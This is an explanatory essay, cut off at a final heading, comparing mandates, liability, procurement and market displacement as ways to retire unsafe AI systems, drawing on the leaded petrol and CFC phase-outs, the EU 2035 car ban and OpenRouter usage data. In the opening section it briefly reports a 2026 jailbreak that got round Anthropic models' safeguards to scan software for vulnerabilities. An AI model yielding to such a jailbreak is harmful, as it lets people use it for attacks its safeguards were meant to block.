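# Should unsafe AI systems be retired by mandate or by market displacement?

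## What retiring an AI system means, and the four ways to bring it about

Retiring an AI system means ending its availability or its use. Developers do this routinely, usually to make room for newer products, and most people barely notice. Retirement becomes contentious when the system is unsafe. A government can then order it out of use, courts can make it expensive to keep, public bodies can refuse to buy it, or everyone can wait for users to move to something newer, which usually happens quickly in this industry. People who agree that a system should be retired may still disagree about which of these methods to rely on, and much of that disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly each method works, what it leaves behind, and who pays.

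Governments do face this choice. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the newest models from Anthropic, the American company behind Claude. Anthropic responded by suspending both for all users, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The department acted because of a "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, which let people use the models to scan software for vulnerabilities. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the flaw minor and said competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shared it. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed both models as active again. In September 2026 a spokesman for the European Commission, the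 EU's executive, told reporters that in extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

### Models, systems and practices

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. A *model version* is one fixed set of weights, released on a date and sold or shared under a name. OpenAI often puts the date in the name, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, two versions of GPT-4o. An *AI system* is a product that combines one or more model versions with an interface, filters and instructions.

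An AI system can stop using a model version that remains available elsewhere. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It has scheduled the API shutdown for 14 January 2027. A firm that had built its own chatbot on GPT-4o could therefore keep running that chatbot for eleven months after ChatGPT users lost access to the model.

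A *practice* is a way of using AI, such as making fake nude images of real people. Lawmakers can end a practice while leaving the models used for it available. Switching off one model version, however, does not end a practice that a dozen other models also support.

How much anyone can do to retire a model also depends on who controls the machines it runs on. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on machines it or its partners control, but not an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download and run.

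### Deprecation, withdrawal and recall

*Deprecation* is a developer's notice that it will stop serving a model version on a stated date. The model remains available until then. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic gave such a notice for Claude Opus 4.5, which it plans to retire on 22 January 2027. Requests to the model will fail after that date.

*Withdrawal* stops further supply. A supermarket that clears a brand of baby food from its shelves has withdrawn it, but the jars already sold stay in people's kitchens. *Recall* aims to get those jars back too, for example by the manufacturer asking buyers to return them. The terms have roughly these meanings in the European Union's general law on consumer product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Because software can't be physically returned, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines recall more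 broadly. Under *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, recalling an AI system also covers "taking out of service or disabling the use".

The grocery comparison only partly fits AI. With a hosted model, the developer supplies every answer, so withdrawal and recall are the same because all use ends when the developer stops supplying it. With an open-weight model, the developer can withdraw the file from its own download page but has no way to recall the copies people have already downloaded.

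Anthropic has "formally retired" Claude Opus 3 but still offers it to paying subscribers. For safety purposes, *retirement* means that a system is no longer available or no longer used, whoever brings that about, so Opus 3 has not yet been retired in this sense.

### Two meanings of "unsafe"

A system may be unsafe because it falls below a fixed standard or because it is worse than an available alternative. It can be unsafe in one sense and not the other. A thirty-year-old car in good repair may pass its annual inspection but protect its driver far less well than a new one, which makes it unsafe only by comparison. If every chatbot on the market gave dangerous medical advice, even the best of them would fail a sensible standard, although no available alternative would be safer.

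EU product safety law uses the fixed standard. A product is safe if it carries no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and compatible with its use. Article 6(2) of the regulation expressly rules out the comparative reading by providing that the existence of less risky products is no ground for treating a product as dangerous. Guidance for AI developers leans the same way. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) advises developers to set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate. It cites a recommendation from NIST, the US standards agency, that developers faced with unacceptable risks should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks.

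Anthropic objected to the June order partly on the grounds that pulling one model protects hardly anybody if a rival with the same flaw stays on sale. A regulator committed to a fixed standard could reply that this is a reason to pull both.

The choice of meaning matters because AI models are replaced so quickly. If newer models are reliably safer, nearly everything on the market becomes unsafe in the comparative sense within a year or two of release. In the fixed sense, an old model may stay acceptable indefinitely, unless new evidence about it emerges or somebody raises the standard.

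### The four routes

A *mandate* is a legal order or rule, made by a legislature, regulator or minister, that a system or practice must end. It may apply to the developer, who then cuts off access, or to users, who break the law if they continue. In both cases, people must stop even if they have no substitute. Bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals are familiar precedents. Mandates are mostly based on the fixed meaning of "unsafe", although lawmakers could write a rule that takes effect only once a better substitute exists.

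*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm that a system causes. Courts rule on it after someone has been harmed, and they don't have to order the system off the market. The developer decides whether the system is worth keeping given what it is likely to owe, and users stop using the system because the developer has withdrawn it, changed it or raised its price. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) gives an early example, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a claim that a chatbot was defectively designed.

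The meaning of "unsafe" that a court applies depends on its jurisdiction. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A better product on the market does not by itself make the older one defective. The directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. American courts more often compare the product with a safer design it could have had. *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* describes the test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, under which the injured person must prove that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. The paper calls this requirement controversial.

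*Procurement* is buying by public bodies, including the conditions they attach. An agency decides as a customer, and its staff stop using a system because the contract has lapsed or the new terms exclude it. Other buyers, including private firms, may keep using the system, though a developer with a large public customer may find it simpler to sell everyone the version that customer will accept. An agency can apply either meaning of unsafe, by setting a minimum that every bidder must meet or by giving weight to safety when it ranks the bids.

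In *market displacement*, users leave a system one at a time because something else is better, cheaper or more convenient, and at some point the developer stops serving the few who remain. No single decision-maker controls the process. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new releases. These retirements count as market displacement because no authority orders them, even if the last users would have preferred to stay. Users compare systems on everything they care about, and safety may be a small part of that, so a harmless system can disappear while a dangerous one with no good rival stays in use.

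The routes also reinforce one another. Under the European Union's directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall, and it presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. A mandate can thus strengthen a later lawsuit. The directive also gives developers a reason to review old versions without waiting for a regulator, because a manufacturer that still controls its software remains liable for defects caused by missing safety updates.

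### What the research on phase-outs covers

Researchers who study the deliberate ending of technologies mostly call it *phase-out*. Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, in *Phase-out*, define it as a policy intervention aimed at "sequentially terminating" a specific technology, substance or process that has negative externalities, meaning harms to people outside the transaction. Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021), in *From terminating to transforming*, include practices as targets too. Their instruments include bans, taxes, performance standards and the removal of subsidies, and they also mention voluntary efforts, such as some carmakers' efforts to give up combustion engines.

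Trencher and colleagues point out that bans and moratoria do not proceed sequentially, as a phase-out does. The June 2026 order is therefore not a phase-out. A developer's deprecation notice has the steps and the date, but it is not backed by public policy.

Trencher and colleagues reviewed 870 English-language papers published between 1970 and the end of 2021 and coded what each one discussed. Substances such as lead and flame retardants were the target in 61% of the papers, technologies such as nuclear plants and lightbulbs in 31%, and processes such as crop burning or dumping waste at sea in 5%. A model version most resembles a technology, while an AI practice most resembles a process, the least-studied category. Even the better-studied cases are imperfect comparisons, since a chemical can stay on sale unchanged for decades, whereas Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models about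 a year after release.

The review's findings on the role of the state seem clear at first. Of the 870 papers, 443 described policy instruments, and command-and-control measures (regulations, binding treaties, compulsory standards) dominated. Their share dipped in the 1990s, when economic and voluntary instruments were in favour, but returned to roughly half of the policies coded from about 2000. Planning tools such as targets and timelines played a larger part in phasing out technologies than in phasing out substances. The reviewers conclude that the literature portrays phase-out as "predominantly driven by state intervention".

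That finding supports mandates less than it seems to. The reviewers defined a phase-out as a policy and searched for papers containing words like "regulation" and "plan". A technology that users simply abandoned would have had little chance of entering the sample, so the review cannot show how often markets displace technologies without a policy. It also counts what scholars discussed, which may differ from what governments did, and the reviewers found that little is known about whether one instrument works better than another. All the cases concern sustainability because the reviewers excluded phase-outs with unrelated motives, such as national security, the stated ground for the order against Anthropic's models.

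### Five tests

The routes can be compared on five criteria, which cover most of what the two sides argue about. *Speed* is the time from the first good evidence of danger to the end of use. *Completeness* is the share of use that ends. A rule scores badly on completeness if it relies on *grandfathering*, which exempts systems already in use from a rule that binds new ones. Any approach that leaves working copies in circulation also scores badly.

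*Accuracy* means picking the right systems to retire, without sparing dangerous ones or removing harmless ones. It also means avoiding *regrettable substitution*, which is replacing a harmful thing with one that proves harmful in another way. Substitutes for the first ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, turned out to warm the climate. Withdrawing an AI system is inaccurate if it drives users to something worse, however bad the old system was.

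*Total cost* includes the work of rebuilding and retesting whatever depended on the old system, and the value lost while the service is unavailable. It also includes the harm the old system does until it is retired, which is easy to leave out because no one is billed for it. The last test is *who bears* that cost: the developer, its customers, taxpayers, or people who never used the system but were harmed by it.

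The routes will not rank the same way on all five criteria. The June 2026 order took both models offline within a day, which is about as fast as a withdrawal can be, and the withdrawal of those models was complete. The order's accuracy was disputed from the start. Some of the burden fell on Anthropic's American customers, who lost access even though the government had not ordered the company to cut them off.

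## The case for mandates

Supporters of mandates start from cases where a product harms people who neither buy nor sell it. In 1970, leaded petrol gave drivers a smoother engine and refiners a sale, but it also put lead into the air that other people's children breathed. Neither drivers nor refiners had much reason to stop, and the people who did had no say in the sale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar harm from older refrigerators and air conditioners. Their chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere, which exposed people everywhere to more ultraviolet light, including people who had no part in making, selling or using the appliances.

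People harmed by a product may not know what is hurting them. Leaded petrol lowered the IQs of a generation of children, yet no single tank caused a measurable injury, as *Regulation Works* (2026) points out. Parents could not trace a child's trouble with reading to the petrol.

Competition makes harmful products harder to withdraw. A firm that withdraws one on its own pays for the substitute and loses customers to rivals that still sell the product, so every firm in an industry may keep selling something that most of them would rather drop. An order that binds all of them removes the competitive disadvantage of stopping. If the order has a date, suppliers and investors also know which product to prepare for.

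This argument applies to some AI harms better than others. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude image never signed up for the service that made it, and a hospital gets no benefit from the model that helped criminals break into its network. The argument is weaker when a chatbot gives its own user bad medical advice, because that user can stop using it if they find out the advice was bad.

Several writers on AI cite the phase-outs of lead and CFCs as precedents. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international institution with a monopoly on building the most advanced AI, and uses both phase-outs as evidence that governments can restrict a dangerous technology and steer industry to a safer one. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) uses leaded petrol as the model for AI that does its job but causes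 unintended harm. The Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI* treats the ozone agreement as proof that the course of AI is not inevitable. The histories do support mandates, but they are more complicated than these short citations suggest.

### Leaded petrol in the United States

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who discovered the effect of lead, had already shown that ethanol also worked. Changing Lanes argues that the company preferred lead because it could not patent ethanol. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, warned in 1925 that leaded petrol was a public health hazard. The market stayed with lead for another fifty years despite her warning and the available substitute.

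A law about smog began the move away from leaded petrol. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut the main smog-forming emissions of new cars by 90%. The companies protested that this was impossible. In a story from a book by the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, retold in the podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (Your Undivided Attention), a General Motors engineer follows a congressional staff member into the men's room and says, "If you tell us to build a clean car, we'll build a clean car." Carmakers responded with the catalytic converter, which lead ruins, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required unleaded fuel in new cars with converters, starting with the 1975 model year. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that the EPA also made filling stations stock unleaded petrol and had carmakers fit fuel inlets that accepted only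 the unleaded nozzle.

The EPA also set out to reduce lead directly, for health reasons. In 1973 it announced a cap on the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, starting at 1.7 grams per gallon by July 1975 and falling in yearly steps to 0.6 grams by July 1978. It then postponed these limits until October 1979. When limits took effect, large refiners had to average 0.8 grams in the first year and 0.5 after that, while the smallest refineries could use as much as 2.65. Because the average included unleaded petrol, a refiner could comply by selling more unleaded fuel without changing its leaded fuel.

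By the early 1980s lead levels had fallen by about 80%, and President Reagan's administration, which wanted to reduce regulation of business, considered relaxing the rules. Manufacturers of lead additives argued that the limits were unnecessary because lead was already on its way out, which is also the argument for market displacement. Most refiners wanted the rules gone too. Then some large refiners, which had already paid for equipment to make high-octane fuel without lead, realised that deregulation would help their less prepared competitors. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the episode, says these firms found they had more to gain from "competitive equity" than from deregulation. New health evidence from the Centers for Disease Control arrived in 1982, and the EPA tightened the rules instead, setting a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol.

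To make this bearable for small refineries, the agency let refiners trade lead rights. Suppose two refineries each made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in one quarter, one using 0.9 grams of lead per gallon and the other 1.3. The first was 20 million grams under its limit and could sell that amount to the second, so together they met the standard. At the prices reported for the early years, under a cent a gram, the second refinery would have paid less than $200,000. From 1985 refiners could also bank unused rights for later. By mid-1987 the rights traded amounted to more than half of all the lead used, and Newell and Rogers estimated that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

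Trading also caused an enforcement problem the EPA had not expected. The limit was a ratio of lead to petrol, so anyone who diluted leaded fuel with alcohol gained lead rights to sell. Hundreds of large service stations did so. By early 1986 the agency was receiving reports from about 600 blenders as well as some 250 refineries, and the blenders' reports were full of errors. While staff processed them by hand, traders may have sold rights that did not exist. Diluting fuel was, though, a cheap way to lower its lead content.

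The largest cut came in 1985. The EPA's March 1985 announcement lowered the limit from 1.1 grams to 0.5 in July of that year and to 0.1 in January 1986. The agency's economists, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, had compared the costs and benefits beforehand. Newell and Rogers give their estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars:

| Effect of the 0.1 gram limit in 1986 | Estimate |
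|---|---|
| Medical care and special schooling avoided for children | about $600 million |
| Less damage from other pollutants | $222 million |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | about $900 million |
| Better fuel economy | about $200 million |
| Less high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke in adults | over $5 billion |
| Cost of replacing the lead, including higher prices | $608 million |

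The blood pressure figure rested on newer and less certain science. Without it, the benefits still came to about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. Agency experts expected the rule to spare 172,000 children from health damage in 1986 alone. In *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, printed beside that forecast, Wilson (1985) called the cut the agency's greatest single step towards eliminating lead in petrol.

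The economists also estimated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost another $149 million and bring between $193 million and $635 million in further benefits. The agency did not impose one because it feared damaging older engines that relied on a little lead. In 1990 Congress passed a law that banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1 January 1996, by which time almost none was left on the market. The EPA (1996) presented the ban as the end of a 25-year effort.

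### How much the rule added

Lead was declining throughout these years because drivers were replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel. Newell and Rogers report the best available estimate of what the limits on refiners added, from a 1989 study by Holley and Anderson. Between 1979 and 1988, the limits accounted for about 36% of the fall in lead, or more than half a million tons that cars would otherwise have emitted. By 1981, the limits and new cars together had reduced lead by as much as new cars alone would have by about 1987.

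The other 64% also depended on a mandate, though someone who prefers market displacement could cite it. Drivers bought those cars because the smog law left carmakers selling nothing else. The 36% is what a second mandate added to the effects of the first, and the estimate doesn't include a scenario with neither. When drivers could choose, they often bought leaded fuel, which sold for about seven cents a gallon less than unleaded. Some people put it in cars designed for unleaded fuel, which wrecked their catalytic converters.

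The manufacturers of lead additives were right that their product was disappearing. The economists expected demand for leaded petrol to shrink anyway, so their estimate of the 1985 rule's cost fell from $608 million in 1986 to $441 million in 1992. Speeding up the decline was still worth several times its cost. That seems to be the strongest lesson for AI from leaded petrol, although its force depends on how long the old product would otherwise have stayed in use. Cars stay on the road for well over a decade, whereas Anthropic deprecates most of its models about a year after release. A rule that ends a hosted model a few months early prevents much less harm than one that removes years of leaded petrol, unless the model is dangerous enough for a few months to matter.

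The limits also changed what refiners built. Kerr and Newell (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, tracked when refineries installed equipment between 1971 and 1995 to replace the octane that lead had provided. Tighter limits led to more installation. Under trading, the refineries that could install the equipment cheaply were the most likely to do so, as economists had hoped. A stricter rule without trading might have produced more new equipment overall, but at a higher cost.

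The rest of the world took much longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, twenty-five years after the American ban and almost a century after Hamilton's warning. Many small aircraft still burned leaded fuel. In Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline*, Peter Newman calls the effort to end leaded petrol a "century-long campaign". Each government had to decide for itself, and one country's ban did little to protect children elsewhere.

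### The Montreal Protocol

Governments acted together on CFCs. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine proposed that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. They forecast a loss of only about 5% over a century, but many American shoppers switched from spray cans to alternatives such as stick deodorants. Spray cans accounted for most CFC use, and their sales plummeted. This was market displacement on a large scale, years before any treaty, but it did not spread to Europe, and European manufacturers gained business by selling to countries such as India. Solomon said on Your Undivided Attention that American companies were losing market share and that the US government came under pressure to seek an agreement that would cover everybody. She doubts that anything would have happened without the shoppers.

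The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains that the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, required countries to cooperate but not to cut anything. That same year, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The readings were so extreme that the scientists first suspected their instruments were faulty. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) reports that NASA's satellites had also recorded the loss, but software had flagged the data as errors. Industry resistance collapsed within two years, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

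About 25 countries joined at first. The agreement first froze production at existing levels, which Solomon thinks was not especially burdensome, and scheduled a 50% cut by the late 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a full phase-out, due by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Governments could exempt uses that were essential for health or safety and had no workable substitute. Asthma inhalers were the main example, since manufacturers needed years to develop and test new propellants.

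Two further provisions dealt with countries that might have preferred to stay out. Members restricted trade with non-members, which made it hard for a country to profit as a haven for CFC manufacturers. Poorer countries got a fund that paid the extra cost of switching, such as the added expense of making refrigerators without CFCs. In Solomon's view, this assured them that they were not being exploited. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

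Solomon calls it an urban myth that the chemical companies gave in because they already had substitutes to sell. She says they believed that alternatives were possible, and that their engineers began sharing what they knew once the agreement existed. Within three years the companies were ready to halve production. Some alternatives were simple, such as cleaning certain electronics with lemon juice and water instead of a CFC solvent. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), who worked on the protocol, credit military organisations as well as companies with developing and introducing alternatives. If this is right, a government can set a limit before a substitute is finished, provided there is a credible route to one. Not all the chemicals the companies chose were good ones. Hydrofluorocarbons warm the climate and later needed a separate agreement.

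Compliance was never complete. In the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs from countries where production was still legal into the United States and Europe, where owners of old air conditioners would pay well for them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended by 2010. They traced much of the rise to eastern China using monitoring stations hundreds of kilometres away, which could detect the gas even if manufacturers hid their factories from inspectors. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

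### What a dated ban does to established firms

In *Dead End Ahead*, Lütkehaus and Hoppmann (2024) found four ways in which the European Union's 2035 end date for registering new petrol and diesel cars, set in 2023, changed what carmakers did. They interviewed 28 people, including senior strategists from nine large manufacturers. They were testing an argument made by economists sceptical of bans, who say that firms will drop a technology by themselves once customers stop valuing it, and that ruling options out wastes money.

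The 2035 ban on selling new combustion cars in Europe settled arguments within carmakers. Most were already investing in electric cars, but some managers still believed that combustion engines would survive. One strategist was glad to tell them: "2035, whether you like it or not, over and done with." The same strategist said that forecasts could not persuade the company's head office, which is outside Europe, but that a written regulation could. The ban also made new engines a poor investment. Combustion cars were still more profitable, which had given every firm a reason to keep making them, but their sales in Europe now had an end date. Since competitors faced the same date, a firm that committed to electric cars did not have to fear that a rival would do better by waiting.

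Firms could also plan backwards from the date. A car model typically sells for six to eight years, so the last new combustion model for Europe should appear between about 2027 and 2029. Managers could then work out when to retrain staff or stop investing in an engine plant. The date also helped carmakers coordinate with businesses they did not control, such as parts suppliers, charging companies and investors.

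These effects were weaker in some firms than in others. Carmakers that had moved early to electric cars said the ban confirmed their existing strategy. Global manufacturers kept developing engines for markets without a ban. Managers who doubted that the 2035 date would hold kept factories and vehicle designs that could handle both technologies, and one described the extra cost as an insurance premium. Their doubts were reasonable, since in December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the target from a 100% cut in emissions to a 90% cut.

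The study is good evidence of how companies plan around a deadline. It cannot show how much faster the industry moved as a result, because it relies on managers' statements about a deadline more than ten years away and has no comparison group of firms without one. An older mandate, California's 1990 requirement that large carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, was less successful. Battery cars were not yet competitive, regulators amended the rule several times, and by the 2000s all the established manufacturers had temporarily given up battery cars.

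A ban also tends to favour whichever substitute is most advanced when the government announces it. For cars, that meant batteries over hydrogen and synthetic fuels. Armitage (2022), in *Technology Adoption and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, studied the same risk in lighting, where early standards and subsidies encouraged people to buy halogen and compact fluorescent bulbs. Those purchases can delay the switch to LEDs, which arrived later but are more efficient. The danger seems serious for AI because it improves so quickly. A rule written around the best safety method of 2026 could keep developers using that method after a better one exists.

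A deadline like 2035 would have little effect on an individual model version, because its developer will probably have retired it long before then. A deadline makes more sense for a practice, or for a feature that many systems share. For instance, a government could give developers eighteen months to stop selling systems that lack a particular safeguard. Developers would then know what to build into the next version, and that their competitors had to build it too.

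### How far the precedents fit AI

About a dozen companies made CFCs when the ozone hole appeared. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* lists this small number among the reasons that ozone was a comparatively easy problem, because fewer companies could block a deal. Similarly, few organisations can build the most advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred organisations, and probably about thirty, could assemble the computing power to train a leading model.

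Models differ from CFCs once they have been made. Someone who used up a canister of CFCs had to buy another, so closing the factories eventually ended the supply. A model does not run out, and anyone who has an open-weight model can copy it for almost nothing. Ordering its developer to retire it would therefore not end the supply.

Regulators could also measure lead and CFCs. The EPA set its lead limits in grams and checked refiners' reports against lead suppliers' sales records. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI system. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the two sides disagreed about whether the flaw was serious. Hausenloy and colleagues would regulate the computing power used in training, which can at least be counted, but they concede that better algorithms weaken the link between computing power and what a model can do. Computing power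 may be even less closely linked to how safe a model is.

The same difficulty affects a proposal that resembles lead trading. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) suggests tradable permits for the computing power behind the most advanced AI, enforced by random audits and rising penalties. Lead trading worked because a gram did much the same damage whichever refinery used it. Two models trained with equal computing power might differ enormously in the harm they do, so a trade between their developers could leave the public worse off. People will also find ways to satisfy whatever ratio a regulator chooses, as the alcohol blenders did.

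*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternatives, and money for countries that would otherwise lose out. It considers AI harder because development is faster, the actors are more varied and the competitive stakes are more immediate. Solomon, who says she is no expert on AI, also expects AI companies to resist more than CFC makers did, because CFCs were not profitable enough to fight hard for, whereas AI companies see enormous sums ahead. She thinks change would require much stronger public demand.

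None of this rules out mandates for AI. In one respect, lead and CFCs are better precedents for retiring AI systems than for halting the development of new ones. Hausenloy and colleagues cite them in support of a halt, but both were products already on sale, which governments removed while the industries that made them carried on.

Solomon also suggests asking how hard a mistake would be to undo. Lead stays in the environment indefinitely and CFCs remain in the air for decades, so every year of delay left harm that no later law could remove. A hosted model can do lasting damage while it runs, but an order can end its use at once. A mistaken order can also be reversed; Anthropic's two models were back in service by December 2026. Delay is more harmful for open-weight models, because each month before an order gives people more time to download copies that the order will not reach.

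## The case for market displacement

Most AI models go out of use through market displacement, without a government order. People who would rely on this process think an order would add little, because it would end a model's use at about the time its users were leaving anyway.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is a prominent advocate of this view. He favours "permissionless innovation", which the institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, with targeted laws for specific abuses. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* discusses his work under the heading "Let the Market Handle It". His position would allow a law against a practice such as making fake nude images, but would leave very little room for an order that takes a general-purpose model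 off the market because a regulator thinks it too risky.

### Why supporters trust users over officials

Supporters doubt that officials can tell which models should be retired. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model responds to a nearly unlimited range of inputs and even its developer cannot predict all its failures. A government certificate would therefore give people false confidence. Users only have to notice failures in their own work, such as a law firm's chatbot that keeps inventing cases, and don't have to decide whether the model is safe in general.

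Lyons objected to approval before release. His objection has less force against an order to withdraw a model, because by then there may be records of real harm. It still applies when people disagree about how serious a flaw is.

Lyons also argues that companies have commercial and reputational reasons to police themselves. His example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back in April 2026 after the company's tests showed that it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. No government had told Anthropic to. Two months later, though, the government acted against Mythos 5 over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. Holding back a release is also easier than withdrawing a product that customers already depend on.

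Bans can also be expensive. In *The Electric Vehicle Transition and the Economics of Banning Gasoline Vehicles*, Holland, Mansur and Yates (2021) modelled the American car market and found that whether a ban is worth its cost depends on how well electric cars substitute for petrol ones. At the level of substitution they estimated for the time, a ban on making petrol cars would have caused a large deadweight loss, a loss to society that no one else's gain offsets. If the two were closer substitutes, a ban could leave society better off. A subsidy for electric cars was the safer choice if regulators might misjudge how close the substitutes were.

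This result supports the case for markets less strongly in AI than in cars. Some customers can change models by editing a single line of text, so for many uses the substitutes are very close. Easy switching speeds up displacement, but it also makes a ban less disruptive.

Rules can also protect large firms. Lyons points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs much more easily than a start-up, and he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". The large refiners that stopped fighting the lead limits in 1982 had a similar motive. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) cites a finding that 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the EU's privacy law took effect, and an estimate that California's privacy law cost businesses $55 billion. Those laws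 put continuing duties on many firms. An order to withdraw one dangerous model would burden its developer and customers but add no paperwork for a start-up.

### How fast users leave

The best evidence that users abandon old models quickly is *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* by Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2 December 2026). They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly all the main companies. They rebuilt its weekly sales from 437 archived copies of its public rankings and, for the latest weeks, from its data service. They matched these sales to an independent testing firm's records of each version's price and benchmark scores. The combined data cover 358 model versions from 41 AI developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

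OpenRouter charges by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. A version's weekly revenue is the number of tokens customers send it times the input price, plus the number it produces times the output price. Its revenue share is that amount divided by the revenue of all paid versions. Customers need a few weeks to adopt a new release, so Zhang and colleagues measured each version's decline from its share at four weeks old.

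Among 62 frontier model versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they appeared, the median version lost half of its revenue share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and about 96% in a year. GPT-4o, for example, reached 18% of OpenRouter's paid revenue and was below 1% a year after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that within four weeks of its successor's release.

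Newer models from other companies accounted for about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how strongly customers prefer to stay with the same company, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none. These estimates depend on the assumption that customers' liking for models at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices stayed constant. The fraction attributed to rivals stays between 76% and 90% if the minimum age is set between 12 and 45 weeks, but drops to 53% at 52 weeks. Rivals were the main cause in each case, though the exact fraction is less certain than "four fifths" suggests.

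Zhang and colleagues studied 277 applications and found that each one was replacing its older models with newer ones, so the decline did not happen because the businesses using old models failed. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within about a week of arriving on OpenRouter.

This means a developer can't keep an old version popular by declining to replace it, because rivals will take its customers. It also means displacement depends on a steady supply of new models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if all the companies selling closed models stopped improving them, open-weight models would still win some customers, but each company would keep about 59% of its market share after a year. A policy that slowed the release of new models would therefore also slow the retirement of old ones.

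### Faster in programming than in role-play

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and the speed of decline varies a good deal between them. For each use, Zhang and colleagues estimated the weekly rate at which a frontier version loses its share of tokens. The share left after a given number of weeks is:

share = starting share × e^(−rate × weeks)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. In programming the rate is 0.081. After 52 weeks the exponent is −0.081 × 52, or about −4.2, and e^(−4.2) is about 0.015, so a version that started with 10% of programming would end the year with 0.15%. In role-play, where people chat with invented characters, the rate is 0.024 and the exponent is about −1.25. About 29% of the starting share remains, so a version that started with 10% of role-play would end the year with 2.9%.

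| Use | Weekly rate of decline | Weeks to lose half | Starting share left after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.081 | 9 | 1.5% |
| Technology | 0.049 | 14 | 8% |
| Legal | 0.031 | 22 | 20% |
| Role-play | 0.024 | 29 | 29% |
| Health | 0.018 | 38 | 39% |
| Translation | 0.000 | no measured decline | 100% |

Translators keep adopting a new version for most of its first year, so the figure for translation averages a long rise with the fall that follows and does not mean that translators never change models. The same problem affects role-play and health to a lesser degree, and their true rates of decline are probably higher than the table shows.

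Customers leave fastest where capability matters most to them. An extra unit of measured capability attracts far more business in programming than in trivia, and programming makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies, so the overall twelve-week half-life mostly describes programmers. This is a problem for anyone relying on displacement for safety, because customers are among the slowest to leave in health and role-play, where a bad answer can hurt the person who asked. Many role-play applications also prefer small models modified by hobbyists, most of which the study could not track individually.

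### A falling share of a growing market

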